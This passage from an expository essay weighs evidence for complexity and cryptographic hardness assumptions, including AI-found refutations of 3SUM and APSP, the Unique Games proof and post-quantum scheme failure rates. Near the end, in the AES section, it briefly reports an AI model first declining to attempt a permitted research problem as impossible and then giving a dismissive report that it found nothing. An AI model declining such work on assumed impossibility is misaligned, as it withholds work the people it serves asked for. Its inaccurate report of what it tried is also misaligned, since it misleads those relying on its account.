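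These results also affected where people looked for algorithms. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) describes such hypotheses as signposts showing researchers where not to look, since a faster algorithm for any of the dependent problems would have refuted the hypothesis. If researchers followed them, few people were looking for faster algorithms for those thirty problems, so the lack of such algorithms was weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seemed.

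### The harder problem behind both

Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to the All-Edges Sparse Triangle problem. Its input is a network with relatively few links, and the task is to decide whether each link belongs to a triangle. In a social network, this means finding which pairs of friends have another friend in common.

This problem had to be hard if either hypothesis was true. Someone who had credence 0.95 in each hypothesis, and treated them as independent, would have been 99.75% sure that the problem was hard. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, many researchers came to see it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field.

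There was also a technical reason for confidence. The best tool for finding triangles is fast matrix multiplication, which fills in a whole table of answers at once. Only a small part of the table is needed for the networks that the reductions produce, but filling in all of it takes about as long as brute force. It seemed plausible that no method could take advantage of needing only some of the entries.

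Claude, Anthropic's model, found a faster algorithm for the following problem. There are two groups of $N$ people each, $D$ clubs, and a list of $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ pairs, each with one person from each group. The task is to count the clubs that each listed pair shares. Checking the pairs one at a time takes about $N^2\sqrt{D}$ steps, and computing the answer for every possible pair takes slightly more than $N^2$. The new algorithm takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps, which is fewer than it would take to write down the answers for every possible pair.

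Fast matrix multiplication repeatedly splits a matrix into smaller blocks until it has a huge number of small multiplications to do. The new algorithm does only the multiplications that at least one pair on the list needs. This works with a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, because the listed pairs can share most of the multiplications they need. It wouldn't save much with most other methods, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried the idea with other methods without success.

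Combined with reductions that were already known or needed only small changes, the algorithm solves 3SUM in $n^{1.9992}$ steps and APSP in $n^{2.9995}$. Claude also checked the main results in Lean. Like the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), this has no practical effect for now. For a billion numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is less than 2% smaller than $n^2$, and the hidden constants are enormous. Even if the constants were equal, the new method would be twice as fast only once a list had about $10^{376}$ numbers.

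### How the reductions spread the speed-up

A reduction from 3SUM to the triangle problem turns any solver for the triangle problem into a solver for 3SUM. Researchers used the reduction as evidence that the triangle problem was hard until they had a fast solver for it, which the same reduction turned into a fast algorithm for 3SUM.

The other reductions then gave a faster algorithm for each problem equivalent to 3SUM or APSP. Several other hypotheses were refuted at the same time, including one about finding the lightest group of $k$ linked points in a network and one about combining two sequences of numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call this "a great success for fine-grained complexity", the field that studies exact exponents, because reductions are as useful for transferring algorithms between problems as for transferring hardness.

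For many other problems, a reduction is known in only one direction. Anyone who could quickly tell whether three of $n$ points in the plane lie on a line could also solve 3SUM quickly, but nobody knows how to do the reverse. So this problem has no faster algorithm than before, but 3SUM no longer provides evidence that it is hard. A safety case that relied on its hardness would have lost the supporting theorem even though nobody had found an attack.

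There were earlier hints that 3SUM might be easier than it looked. A method allowed to test sums of six numbers needs only about $n\log^2 n$ tests, although nobody knew how to choose the tests quickly. And if no three numbers add up to zero, there is always a proof of this that a computer can check in about $n^{1.5}$ steps. Researchers had proved that 3SUM takes about $n^2$ steps for some types of algorithm, such as those that learn about the input only by testing the sign of weighted sums of up to three numbers. The new algorithm isn't of this type, because it first hashes the numbers, replacing them with their remainders on division by a prime.

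Satisfiability had no hints like those against the 3SUM hypothesis, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams gave as one sign that refuting the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) might require other techniques. OpenAI refuted SETH with other techniques before the end of the month. The lack of hints was therefore not a good reason to trust SETH, even if the hints against the 3SUM hypothesis may have been a good reason to doubt it.

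### Simpler algorithms and more refutations

The original explanation of the key step took about 18 pages. Karingula and Lovett soon cut it to seven using swarms of AI agents. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then presented a different 3SUM algorithm whose full description takes about five pages.

The algorithm uses binary digits. In binary, 5 is 101, 2 is 010 and their sum, 7, is 111. The positions of the ones in 7 are exactly those in 5 together with those in 2, so a question about adding numbers becomes a question about combining sets. This fails when a sum involves carrying, as in 5 + 1 = 6, or 101 + 001 = 110. The algorithm therefore scrambles all the numbers at random in a way that preserves sums, and repeats this until any solution is likely to have appeared at least once without a carry. It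 then finds which sets on one list are made up of two non-overlapping sets from the other lists. A standard technique does this by filling in a table, and the algorithm can easily fill in only the entries it needs.

Björklund and colleagues had published that shortcut in 2010 for a different purpose, and in 2022 another researcher had circulated a note with some ideas similar to the rest of the method. Specialists therefore had the main ingredients of a fairly simple, five-page refutation for years without seeing how to combine them, even though the 3SUM problem was famous and takes one sentence to state. Estimates of how likely researchers were to find an algorithm if it existed should take this into account.

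In November Chan and colleagues also refuted the $k$-SUM hypothesis for every odd $k$. The $k$-SUM problem is to find $k$ numbers that add up to zero, and the hypothesis was that the best possible exponent is $k/2$, rounded up. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to improve on this for any $k$ above 3, and suggested that one reason was the lack of a good way to break a $k$-SUM problem into smaller ones of the same kind. Finding five numbers that add up to zero, for example, now takes slightly less than $n^3$ steps. The hypothesis is still open for even $k$.

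### Moving old results to a new hypothesis

Fischer's note recovers many of the geometric lower bounds from a different hypothesis. He wrote it partly to help colleagues who were teaching the subject that term and had lost much of their syllabus.

One of Fischer's examples is a long, rod-shaped robot that has to get from one room to another through small holes in a series of parallel walls. The original proof has three walls. The rod can get through only if three holes, one in each wall, lie on a straight line, which happens exactly when a 3SUM problem has a solution. Fischer adds a fourth wall, so the rod now needs four holes in a line. Their positions form an arithmetic progression (a sequence with equal gaps), such as 5, 7, 9 and 11. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

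The new starting point is the $k$-AP hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can decide in $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, whether a set of whole numbers between 1 and $N$ contains $k$ numbers in arithmetic progression. Fischer's results require the hypothesis for only one value of $k$, and they cover nineteen geometric problems. They don't cover the problem of finding three points on a line, which is proved hard in a different way.

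Fischer gives two reasons to trust the new hypothesis. The fastest known algorithms save only tiny factors, and the technique that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis works on relationships among three things, whereas a four-term progression involves four. But the second reason covers only one technique. That technique didn't extend to 5SUM either, and a different one refuted the 5SUM hypothesis within weeks. The $k$-AP hypothesis is also much younger than the 3SUM hypothesis was when it was refuted. In October OpenAI used AI to prove a new bound on how large a set of numbers can be without containing a progression. The bound gives a slightly faster algorithm, but not one fast enough to refute the $k$-AP hypothesis. It would be odd to have as much credence in the recovered results as people had in the originals in September.

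Fischer argues that whether a hypothesis is true matters less than whether it marks the limits of current techniques. This standard makes sense for researchers choosing what to work on, because a hypothesis that later proves false may still have saved them from wasting time. A safety case needs a stricter standard, because an attacker may have a technique that nobody else has yet.

### The Unique Games conjecture before the proof

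Khot proposed the Unique Games conjecture in 2002 because the usual methods of proving NP-hardness had failed on several well-known problems. The conjecture concerns networks in which each link has a rule pairing each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from networks where every colouring breaks nearly all of them.

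For years much of the news seemed bad for the conjecture. The blog post *unique games a three act play* (May 2010) mentions many results "chipping away" at it. One line of work showed that the problem is easy on expanders, which are networks too well connected to be split into large parts by cutting a few links. Later that year Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer published an algorithm that works on every network of $n$ points in about $2^{n^{\delta}}$ steps, where $\delta$ shrinks with the share of rules that must fail. If $\delta$ were 1/2, a network of 10,000 points would take about $2^{100}$ steps, compared with more than $2^{10{,}000}$ for trying every colouring.

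Some researchers took this as evidence against the conjecture. The NP-hard problems they knew seemed to need close to $2^n$ steps, so they thought a problem that needed far fewer might not be NP-hard. But an NP-hard problem can also be solvable in far fewer steps if the reduction from 3-SAT produces very large networks.

The best evidence for Khot's conjecture came in 2018, when a group including Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of the 2-to-2 theorem. The theorem concerns looser rules, which match each colour at one end of a link with two colours at the other. It states that it is NP-hard to tell networks where some colouring obeys nearly all the loose rules from networks where every colouring breaks nearly all of them. Each loose rule combines two strict ones, and a colouring that obeys the loose rule obeys exactly one of them. It follows that Unique Games is NP-hard when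 the best colouring obeys about half of the strict rules. Khot's conjecture says the problem is hard even when the best colouring obeys nearly all of them, so people described the theorem as getting halfway to the conjecture.

The theorem also weakened the argument from the 2010 algorithm. Steurer had already shown that a similar algorithm works for the looser problem, which was now known to be NP-hard. The 2010 algorithm was therefore not much evidence that the stricter problem is not NP-hard.

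Even so, experts still disagreed. Aaronson writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted the conjecture, although many of her colleagues did.

Progress on algorithms would have been a poor guide to whether either conjecture was true. The Unique Games Conjecture was true even though researchers kept finding better algorithms for the problem, and the 3SUM hypothesis was false despite decades of almost no progress. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to treat a lack of partial progress as strong evidence that a problem is hard.

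### The proof, and what now depends only on P ≠ NP

On 11 September 2026 Minzer began to receive messages asking whether he was close to settling the conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), he thought it was a joke until he heard a rumour that OpenAI had a proof. He and two colleagues hurried to publish a major result of their own. OpenAI's paper is dated 23 September and came out on 6 October, so for more than three weeks people outside the company had heard of a proof they couldn't read.

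The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT that turns any formula into a network with a fixed number of colours. If the formula has a solution, some colouring obeys at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules, and if not, no colouring obeys more than a fraction $\delta$. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. The proof relies on a new error-correcting code that Moshkovitz called "some alien craziness". She could not read the paper without help from an AI model. Gasarch reports on the blog Computational Complexity that his co-blogger Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version and got one. Because there is a formal proof in Lean, nobody has to understand the argument to be confident in the result.

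The proof strengthens what is known about Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the people in a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If the best division has 1,000 such links, an algorithm from the 1990s is guaranteed to find one with at least 878 on average. Before the proof, researchers knew that guaranteeing more than about 941 was NP-hard, but ruling out a fast algorithm that guarantees 900 required assuming the Unique Games conjecture, whereas now it requires assuming only that P ≠ NP.

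The earlier limits in this table come from *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026), the result that Minzer's group hurried to publish.

| Problem | Impossible before, if P ≠ NP | Impossible now, if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | Guaranteeing more than 94.1% of the best division | Guaranteeing more than 87.8% |
| Choosing the fewest towns that touch every road | Guaranteeing less than 1.41 times the fewest | Guaranteeing less than twice the fewest |
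| Colouring a network that needs only three colours | Always managing with five colours | Always managing with any fixed number of colours |

"Impossible" here means that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the task on every input. The result in the last row doesn't follow from Unique Games, because a proper colouring must satisfy every rule and Unique Games allows a few to fail. Fei and colleagues proved that result by strengthening the methods behind the 2018 theorem, and they used AI only for polishing and proofreading.

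According to Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI also published direct proofs that don't use Unique Games for the first two rows and for two other problems. One of these other problems is to remove the fewest junctions from a network of one-way streets so that nobody can drive in a circle. For both of these other problems, the direct proofs show that it is NP-hard to guarantee a solution within any fixed multiple of the best. A mistake in the Unique Games proof would therefore not invalidate the results that have direct proofs.

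Suppose someone in August had credence 0.6 in Unique Games and 0.98 in P ≠ NP, and treated the two as independent. Their credence that no fast algorithm guarantees 90% of the best division would have been at least 0.59, and not much higher unless they had another reason to believe it. That credence should now be at least 0.98. Despite this large increase, the result gives little support to an operational claim, because it still concerns the worst networks and arbitrarily large ones.

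### Other conjectures settled in 2026

Unique Games was one of 372 groups of related problems in OpenAI's October release, which contained 722 papers. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The table below lists some of the best-known results from that release and from other AI work in 2026.

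| Conjecture or question | What it says or asks | Outcome | As most experts expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = BPL | A computer with very little memory gains nothing important from tossing coins | True | Yes |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | For problems without special structure, quantum computers need at most polynomially fewer queries on typical inputs | True | Yes |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (weaker than the Riemann hypothesis) | The zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the primes are spread out, all have a real part no greater than some fixed number below 1 | True (7/8 is such a number) | Yes |
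| Unitary synthesis | Can a quantum computer perform any quantum operation efficiently if it can consult the right table of classical answers? | Yes | No |
| Hadwiger | A network that needs $k$ colours can be shrunk to $k$ points that are all linked to each other | False | Probably not |
| Jacobian | A polynomial map that changes all small volumes by the same factor never sends two points to the same place | False | Probably not |
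| Invariant subspace | Does every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space have something like the axis of a rotation? | No | Opinion was divided |

Aaronson writes that L = BPL was never in serious doubt, and that the answer on unitary synthesis was the opposite of what most researchers expected. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, used an unreleased Anthropic model and checked the proof in Lean. The last column is a rougher judgement for the other rows. For example, people had proved Hadwiger's conjecture for up to six colours, which made it look plausible but left infinitely many cases open.

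The Jacobian conjecture shows how little a refutation can take. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1939. In July Claude Fable found a map that sends each point $(x, y, z)$ to the point with coordinates

$$\begin{aligned}P &= (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ Q &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ R &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.\end{aligned}$$

*87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, explains that the map doubles every small volume and flips it like a mirror image. The conjecture implies that such a map never sends two different points to the same place. But this one sends both $(1, -1, 5)$ and $(0, 2, -16)$ to $(0, 2, 0)$, which anyone can check by hand in a few minutes.

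It would be useful to know how many of OpenAI's 372 results went the way experts expected. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) has the closest published figures. It reports that OpenAI presented 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, and that 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the most prominent groups, of which at least six (16%) are counterexamples.

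These percentages don't measure how often experts were wrong. A general argument can also refute a conjecture, as the 3SUM algorithm did, so the share of refutations could be higher than 21%. But some counterexamples may have surprised nobody. The answer on unitary synthesis surprised most experts even though it was a positive result.

### Why settled conjectures are a misleading sample

A single algorithm refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, but nobody knows how to prove that kind of lower bound for ordinary programs. If the hypothesis had been true, it would almost certainly still be open and so absent from any list of settled conjectures.

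Let $f$ be the share of hardness hypotheses that are false, $a$ the chance that someone refutes a false one within some period, and $b$ the chance that someone proves a true one. The expected share of refutations among the settled hypotheses is then roughly

$$\frac{fa}{fa+(1-f)b}.$$

If $b$ is zero, this equals 100% no matter how small $f$ is. A field's record could consist entirely of refutations even if 99% of its hypotheses were true.

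A better method is to list hypotheses in advance and include the open ones in the count. The expected share of the list that gets refuted is $fa$, which can't be more than $f$. This method therefore tends to understate how many hypotheses are false, while counting only settled ones tends to overstate it whenever false hypotheses are easier to settle than true ones. Suppose a safety team lists 20 hypotheses, and a year later people have refuted four and proved one. Leaving aside the effects of chance, the share that are false is between 4/20 and 4/5. The record alone doesn't justify a narrower range.

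OpenAI's release has a similar problem. According to Leech and colleagues, the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved about 9%. The conjectures among the solved problems may be more or less likely to be true than those among the rest.

Long before 2026, researchers in fine-grained complexity had adopted three central hypotheses, about 3SUM, APSP and satisfiability. All three were false. Sampling bias can't explain this, because the field chose the hypotheses before any of them was resolved, which is rare for a list of conjectures. But the three refutations amount to only two discoveries, since one algorithm refuted two of the hypotheses.

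Unlike many hardness assumptions, each of the three conjectures also held that the exponent of the best known algorithm was exactly right, so an improvement of 0.0005 was enough to refute it. Factoring algorithms, by contrast, could improve a great deal without refuting the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm factors whole numbers. The bad record of the three is therefore a strong reason to doubt other claims that today's best algorithm can't be beaten, such as the $k$-AP hypothesis, but a much weaker reason to doubt that factoring is hard.

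The bias is also smaller for some conjectures than for others. Unique Games is the conjecture that a certain problem is NP-hard, meaning that a certain reduction exists, so a single construction was enough to prove it. A fast algorithm for the problem would have refuted the conjecture only if P ≠ NP. Proving L = BPL similarly required a method for doing without coin tosses. A team that uses past conjectures to estimate its credence in a new one should therefore ask what it would have taken to prove or refute each one.

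## How cryptographers grade assumptions and how often assumptions have failed

Cryptographers have relied on unproven assumptions since the 1970s. Before trusting one, they ask how anyone would find out if it were false and whether it differs from the claim it is supposed to support. Many cryptographic schemes have failed, many of them soon after experts approved them.

### Assumptions that a public challenge can refute

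Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who has designed a signature scheme. When her colleague Bob asks what assumption it depends on, she gives one that barely differs from the claim that nobody can forge signatures in her scheme. Even a correct proof from such an assumption could give Bob no further reason to believe the scheme is secure.

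Naor grades an assumption by how much work it takes to set a public challenge and check an answer. The designer publishes a problem, such as a large number to factor, that anyone who can break the assumption should be able to solve. Solving it would convince everybody else that the assumption can be broken. Naor states each assumption as a concrete claim that no attacker who runs for time $t$ on problems of size $n$ succeeds with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

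The assumption that factoring is hard gets the top grade, but only if the challenge is carefully designed. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, and someone can factor two in every million of the numbers that a key generator produces. This refutes the assumption, but a challenge with one number in it would almost certainly miss these weak numbers. Naor's challenge instead supplies a hash function and a target value, and a solver can factor any number of the right kind that hashes to the target. So many numbers qualify that at least one is very likely to be weak. The challenge is still a few lines long, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors and hashing the result.

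The assumption behind RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, is slightly stronger than the assumption that factoring is hard. Naor found no similar way to shorten the challenge for RSA, so it would have to list about a million separate problems. He gives a lower grade to assumptions about attackers who can request examples they choose before they attack. Nobody can write out such a challenge in advance, so a judge would have to run the attacker's program and answer its requests.

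Some assumptions fail the test completely. One is that anybody who produces a certain pair of numbers must know the secret exponent that links them. Refuting it would require showing that a program produces such pairs even though nobody could extract the exponent from it, and no answer to a challenge could show that.

An assumption's grade affects how much a safety team can learn from the lack of a refutation, though it doesn't measure how likely the assumption is to be true. If factoring numbers of a certain size were easy, someone could prove it quickly by factoring one. Even if the assumption about exponents were false, people who suspected so might be unable to show it, so decades without a refutation would be weaker evidence that it is true.

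Naor's test also works better for operational claims than for asymptotic conjectures. For example, no public challenge would have exposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) as false, because its refutation doesn't help with formulas of any practical size.

### Simple assumptions and tailored ones

The claim "this signature scheme is secure" is falsifiable, because a forger could refute it by publishing a forgery, so requiring falsifiability alone doesn't rule out Alice's circular argument. In 2016 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai proposed that an assumption should also be independent of the scheme that relies on it. They were worried by a rapid increase in new assumptions that were complicated to state and hard to separate from particular designs.

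The hardness of factoring meets this criterion because it can be stated without mentioning signatures or encryption. Mathematicians were trying to factor large numbers long before anyone used them as keys, and a fast method would interest people who have never heard of the company's signature scheme. An assumption tailored to one scheme gets attention mainly from the scheme's designers and a few rivals. The designers can also adjust the assumption until their proof works, which makes it more likely to be false.

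Goldwasser and Kalai also separate general assumptions from specific ones. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The general assumption is that some one-way function exists, and a specific assumption is that a particular function is one. If a team gave each of ten candidate functions a credence of 0.7 and treated them as independent, its credence that at least one is a one-way function would be 0.999994. However, the company's server runs a particular function, so the safety case can use only the 0.7 credence in that function. As with the planted clique assumptions described earlier, the version that is easiest to believe gives the least direct support to the operational claim.

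### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are all consistent with what mathematicians can prove. They differ in which general assumptions are true, and therefore in which kinds of cryptography are possible.

| World | What is true there | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something with the same practical effect | Almost nothing that relies on attackers having limited computing power |
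| Heuristica | Some problems in NP have hard cases, but typical cases are easy | Almost nothing |
| Pessiland | Typical cases are hard, but nobody can generate hard problems together with their answers | Almost nothing |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | Sign instructions, and encrypt messages between people who already share a key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Encrypt messages to strangers as well |

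A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only the strict form of Algorithmica.

Signatures would still work in a world that had one-way functions but no public-key encryption. Leslie Lamport showed in the 1970s that they need only a one-way function $f$. To sign a single yes-or-no answer, the company picks two random secret numbers, $x$ and $y$, and publishes $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ in advance. It signs "yes" by revealing $x$ and "no" by revealing $y$. Anyone can apply $f$ to check the number, but to change a "yes" to a "no", a forger must find a number that $f$ sends to $f(y)$, which means reversing $f$. With 256 such pairs, the company can sign the 256-bit hash of any instruction. Each set of pairs works only once, so modern versions organise many sets into a tree that lets one short public key cover them all.

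The company in the signature example could therefore keep its check on changes to the safeguards even if factoring turned out to be easy, by switching to a scheme of this type. It would have no such fallback for receiving encrypted reports from people it had never met.

### Whether security proofs make systems safer

Koblitz and Menezes dispute the weight cryptographers give to reductions. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argue that proving theorems is often of limited relevance to public-key security and frequently leads to papers that are "confusing and misleading". They later reviewed fifteen years of their own criticisms in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. There they criticize proofs about incompletely described protocols, with Bluetooth as an example, and definitions of security that leave out things real attackers can do. For instance, a definition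 may give the attacker every signature the server produces but not the time the server took to produce it, so a proof based on that definition doesn't cover timing attacks.

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calls their position "utterly wrong", mainly because cryptography deals with adversaries. A bridge designer can learn from experience what loads to expect. A cryptographer's intuition about what will go wrong is a poor guide, because an attacker arrives after the design is finished and deliberately creates conditions the cryptographer didn't foresee. Goldreich thinks cryptographers can justify assumptions about how much an attacker can compute, but not about which strategy the attacker will use.

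He also rejects the suggestion that, since every proof needs some assumption, one might as well assume that the system is secure. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Most people who hear the definition doubt that such proofs could exist for any hard problem, but they exist if one-way functions do. That is a much simpler assumption, and it fits the familiar experience that some things are easier to do than to undo. Someone with credence 0.2 that zero-knowledge proofs exist and 0.95 that one-way functions exist should raise the first number to at least 0.95 after checking the theorem.

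Goldreich says that Koblitz and Menezes don't object to any of the popular hardness assumptions. The dispute is about the gap between a theorem and a working system, and the failures of OCB2 and the Fiat–Shamir method, described earlier, support Koblitz and Menezes on this point. But these failures don't justify relying on intuition instead of proofs, since Inoue and Minematsu broke OCB2 by reading its proof closely.

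Data could show whether schemes with security proofs fail less often than other schemes, but Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, found no study that had tested this. One of the texts he criticises recommends proofs on the basis of isolated anecdotes. Another lists many failures of "provably secure" schemes without counting how many schemes had proofs and how many did not. Researchers would also have to decide which proofs count, because anyone can prove that a scheme is as secure as itself.

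### Sudden failures

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed one of the first public-key encryption schemes, based on the knapsack problem of finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. The problem is NP-hard in general but easy if each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, as in 2, 3, 6, 13. To make 16 from this list, one has to use 13, which leaves 3.

The receiver starts with an easy list like this one and disguises it by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 31. The receiver publishes the resulting list, which is 3, 20, 9, 4. A sender who wants to send the pattern "no, yes, no, yes" adds the second and fourth published numbers and sends 24. The receiver multiplies 24 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 31. The result is 16, which the receiver can easily split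 into 13 and 3, the fourth and second numbers on the original list. An eavesdropper who sees only the published list and the total appears to face an ordinary knapsack problem, which would be hard with a long enough list.

Adi Shamir broke the Merkle-Hellman knapsack scheme in 1982. The knapsack problem is still NP-hard, but the scheme's security depended on the problem being hard for the disguised lists it used, and those lists had more structure than they appeared to have.

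Two schemes in a competition run by NIST failed in a similar way forty years later. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, relied on certain systems of quadratic equations being hard to solve. In 2022 Ward Beullens showed that an ordinary laptop could recover a secret key in an average of 53 hours. SIKE, based on a method from 2011, relied on a route between two elliptic curves being hard to find. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on it a few weeks after NIST advanced it to the competition's fourth round. Anthropic says the attack took an hour on a laptop, and Bernstein cites a run of about ten minutes. Larger keys didn't help, because an improved attack soon broke a much larger version in 11 seconds.

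The general problems behind these schemes still look hard. Nobody knows a fast way to solve arbitrary systems of quadratic equations or to find routes between arbitrary elliptic curves. Each scheme used a special version of its problem to give the legitimate user a secret shortcut, and that version turned out to be easier. This supports Goldwasser and Kalai's suspicion of tailored assumptions.

### Erosion

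Some assumptions weaken gradually. In 1977 the inventors of RSA published a 129-digit number as a challenge, and one of them estimated that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994 with a better algorithm and about 1,600 computers. According to Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*, AI has now helped to factor two more challenge numbers, RSA-260 and the 270-digit RSA-896. Privacy International attributes these records to large amounts of computation rather than any new mathematical weakness.

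The record has therefore grown by about 141 digits in 32 years, or 4.4 digits a year. The 2,048-bit keys in common use have 617 digits, which factoring records would reach in about 79 years at the same pace. An engineer could use this trend to choose a key size, with a generous margin in case progress sped up. But the trend can't be used to predict a sudden failure like that of SIKE, whose record looked good until the week it was broken.

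Estimates of lattice security have also fallen. Bernstein (2020) pointed out that asymptotic security levels for lattice schemes had been 42% higher ten years earlier, so a key rated at 142 bits in 2010 would have been rated at about 100 bits in 2020. He treats such losses as warnings about future risk, even when the scheme is still secure enough.

Other schemes have lasted well. Robert McEliece proposed an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes in 1978, the same year as the knapsack scheme. Researchers broke his original key size in 2008, but nobody has published a practical attack on the larger keys recommended today. AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data with a shared key, has resisted attack since NIST adopted it in 2001. Hash-based signatures, which descend from Lamport's idea, also have a good record. Neither AES nor hash-based signatures need a problem with a hidden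 shortcut, so their designers could avoid the kind of structure that attackers exploited in the knapsack scheme, Rainbow and SIKE.

### Failure rates in the post-quantum competition

Famous cases can't give a failure rate, because nobody lists the obscure schemes that survived. Bernstein's study avoids this problem by starting with all 69 complete submissions that NIST posted in 2017 for its competition to find quantum-resistant encryption and signature schemes. He then checked which had failed by November 2023.

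He counted a scheme as broken if published attacks showed that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than finding an AES key by trying all $2^{128}$ possibilities. Where the evidence was unclear, he counted it as unbroken.

| Group | Schemes | Known to be broken by November 2023 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Those that survived the first round of public review | 48 | 12 | 25% |
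| Those that NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Bernstein expected some readers to put the failure rate below 10%, at least after a round of review. If each of the 28 schemes NIST chose had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of ten or more failures would be about 1 in 4,000.

NIST also did worse than chance. It chose 10 of the 12 surviving schemes that later failed, but only 18 of the 36 that didn't. Someone choosing 28 of the 48 at random would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly, if the schemes failed independently. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, and that fast schemes may be less secure. Researchers may instead have looked harder for attacks on the schemes NIST had chosen. In that case the rejected schemes are no safer, and their failure rate is low (2 out of 20) only because they were studied less.

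The failures weren't independent, though. Four of the ten chosen schemes that failed were based on the same kind of code and failed together, and two others were close relatives broken by the same attack. Counting each of these groups once leaves six failures among 24 schemes, or 25%. Twelve of the 18 surviving schemes depend on lattices, and if a single discovery broke all twelve, the failure rate for NIST's choices would rise from 36% to 79%. The 28 schemes therefore provide much less information than 28 independent trials would.

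### What the failure rates can estimate

These rates are most useful for a team that wants to rely on a fairly new public-key scheme. A quarter of the schemes that survived the first round had failed within about five years, or roughly 6% a year if the risk was constant. At that rate, a scheme would have a 16% chance of failing during a three-year deployment. The risk probably falls as a scheme gets older, but SIKE's failure shows that it doesn't vanish after ten years.

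Bernstein repeatedly warns that the true failure rates could be much higher than the known ones, because a scheme that nobody has broken may still be breakable and because his rule for unclear cases lowers the count of failures. He mentions a model in which every scheme can be broken given enough research time, but this model fits any possible record, because any unbroken scheme can be explained as needing more time.

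The rates also combine very different failures. Someone had demonstrated an attack on 20 of the 33 broken schemes, and the attack on WalnutDSA forges signatures in under a second. Bernstein also counts EMBLEM as broken, because an attack would take at most about $2^{136}$ operations instead of the required $2^{143}$. At a billion operations a second, $2^{136}$ operations would take nearly three trillion trillion years. A safety team that needs only the operational claim could reasonably leave EMBLEM out of its count of failures.

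BIG QUAKE and Round2 failed because their designers made mistakes in combining the parts, while the underlying problems remained as hard as before. The 25% rate is therefore an estimate of how often whole schemes fail, and the rate for hardness assumptions alone would be lower. The rate for whole schemes is usually more relevant to a safety case, as long as the team doesn't discount for design errors a second time.

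The 25% rate doesn't apply to RSA or AES, because both had survived decades of attack before the competition began. The rates also don't apply to mathematical conjectures such as P ≠ NP. The data end in 2023, when people still did nearly all the searching for attacks. If AI systems find attacks that people would have missed, as Anthropic's model did with HAWK, the rate for the next five years could be much higher.

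### AES and other ciphers in 2026

AI systems have now tested some of the assumptions that have held up best. AES encrypts data by scrambling it in repeated rounds, and its 128-bit version uses ten. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how close attacks are to breaking the full cipher. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made the best attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster. The attack doesn't work on the full ten rounds, and even on seven it requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take over a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

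The model took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At first the model did not attempt the problem, on the grounds that it was impossible. It reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". That report was poor evidence, like GPT 5.4's mistaken answer about the low-degree conjecture.

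Mythos made more progress on a less famous cipher called LEA. The best previous attack on a version with 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed $2^{86}$ steps, while the new one recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. As with AES, the full cipher is unaffected. Anthropic expects that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may have weaknesses that AI models will soon find. If so, a team's credence in a cipher should depend heavily on how much scrutiny it has had.

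### Anthropic's lattice papers

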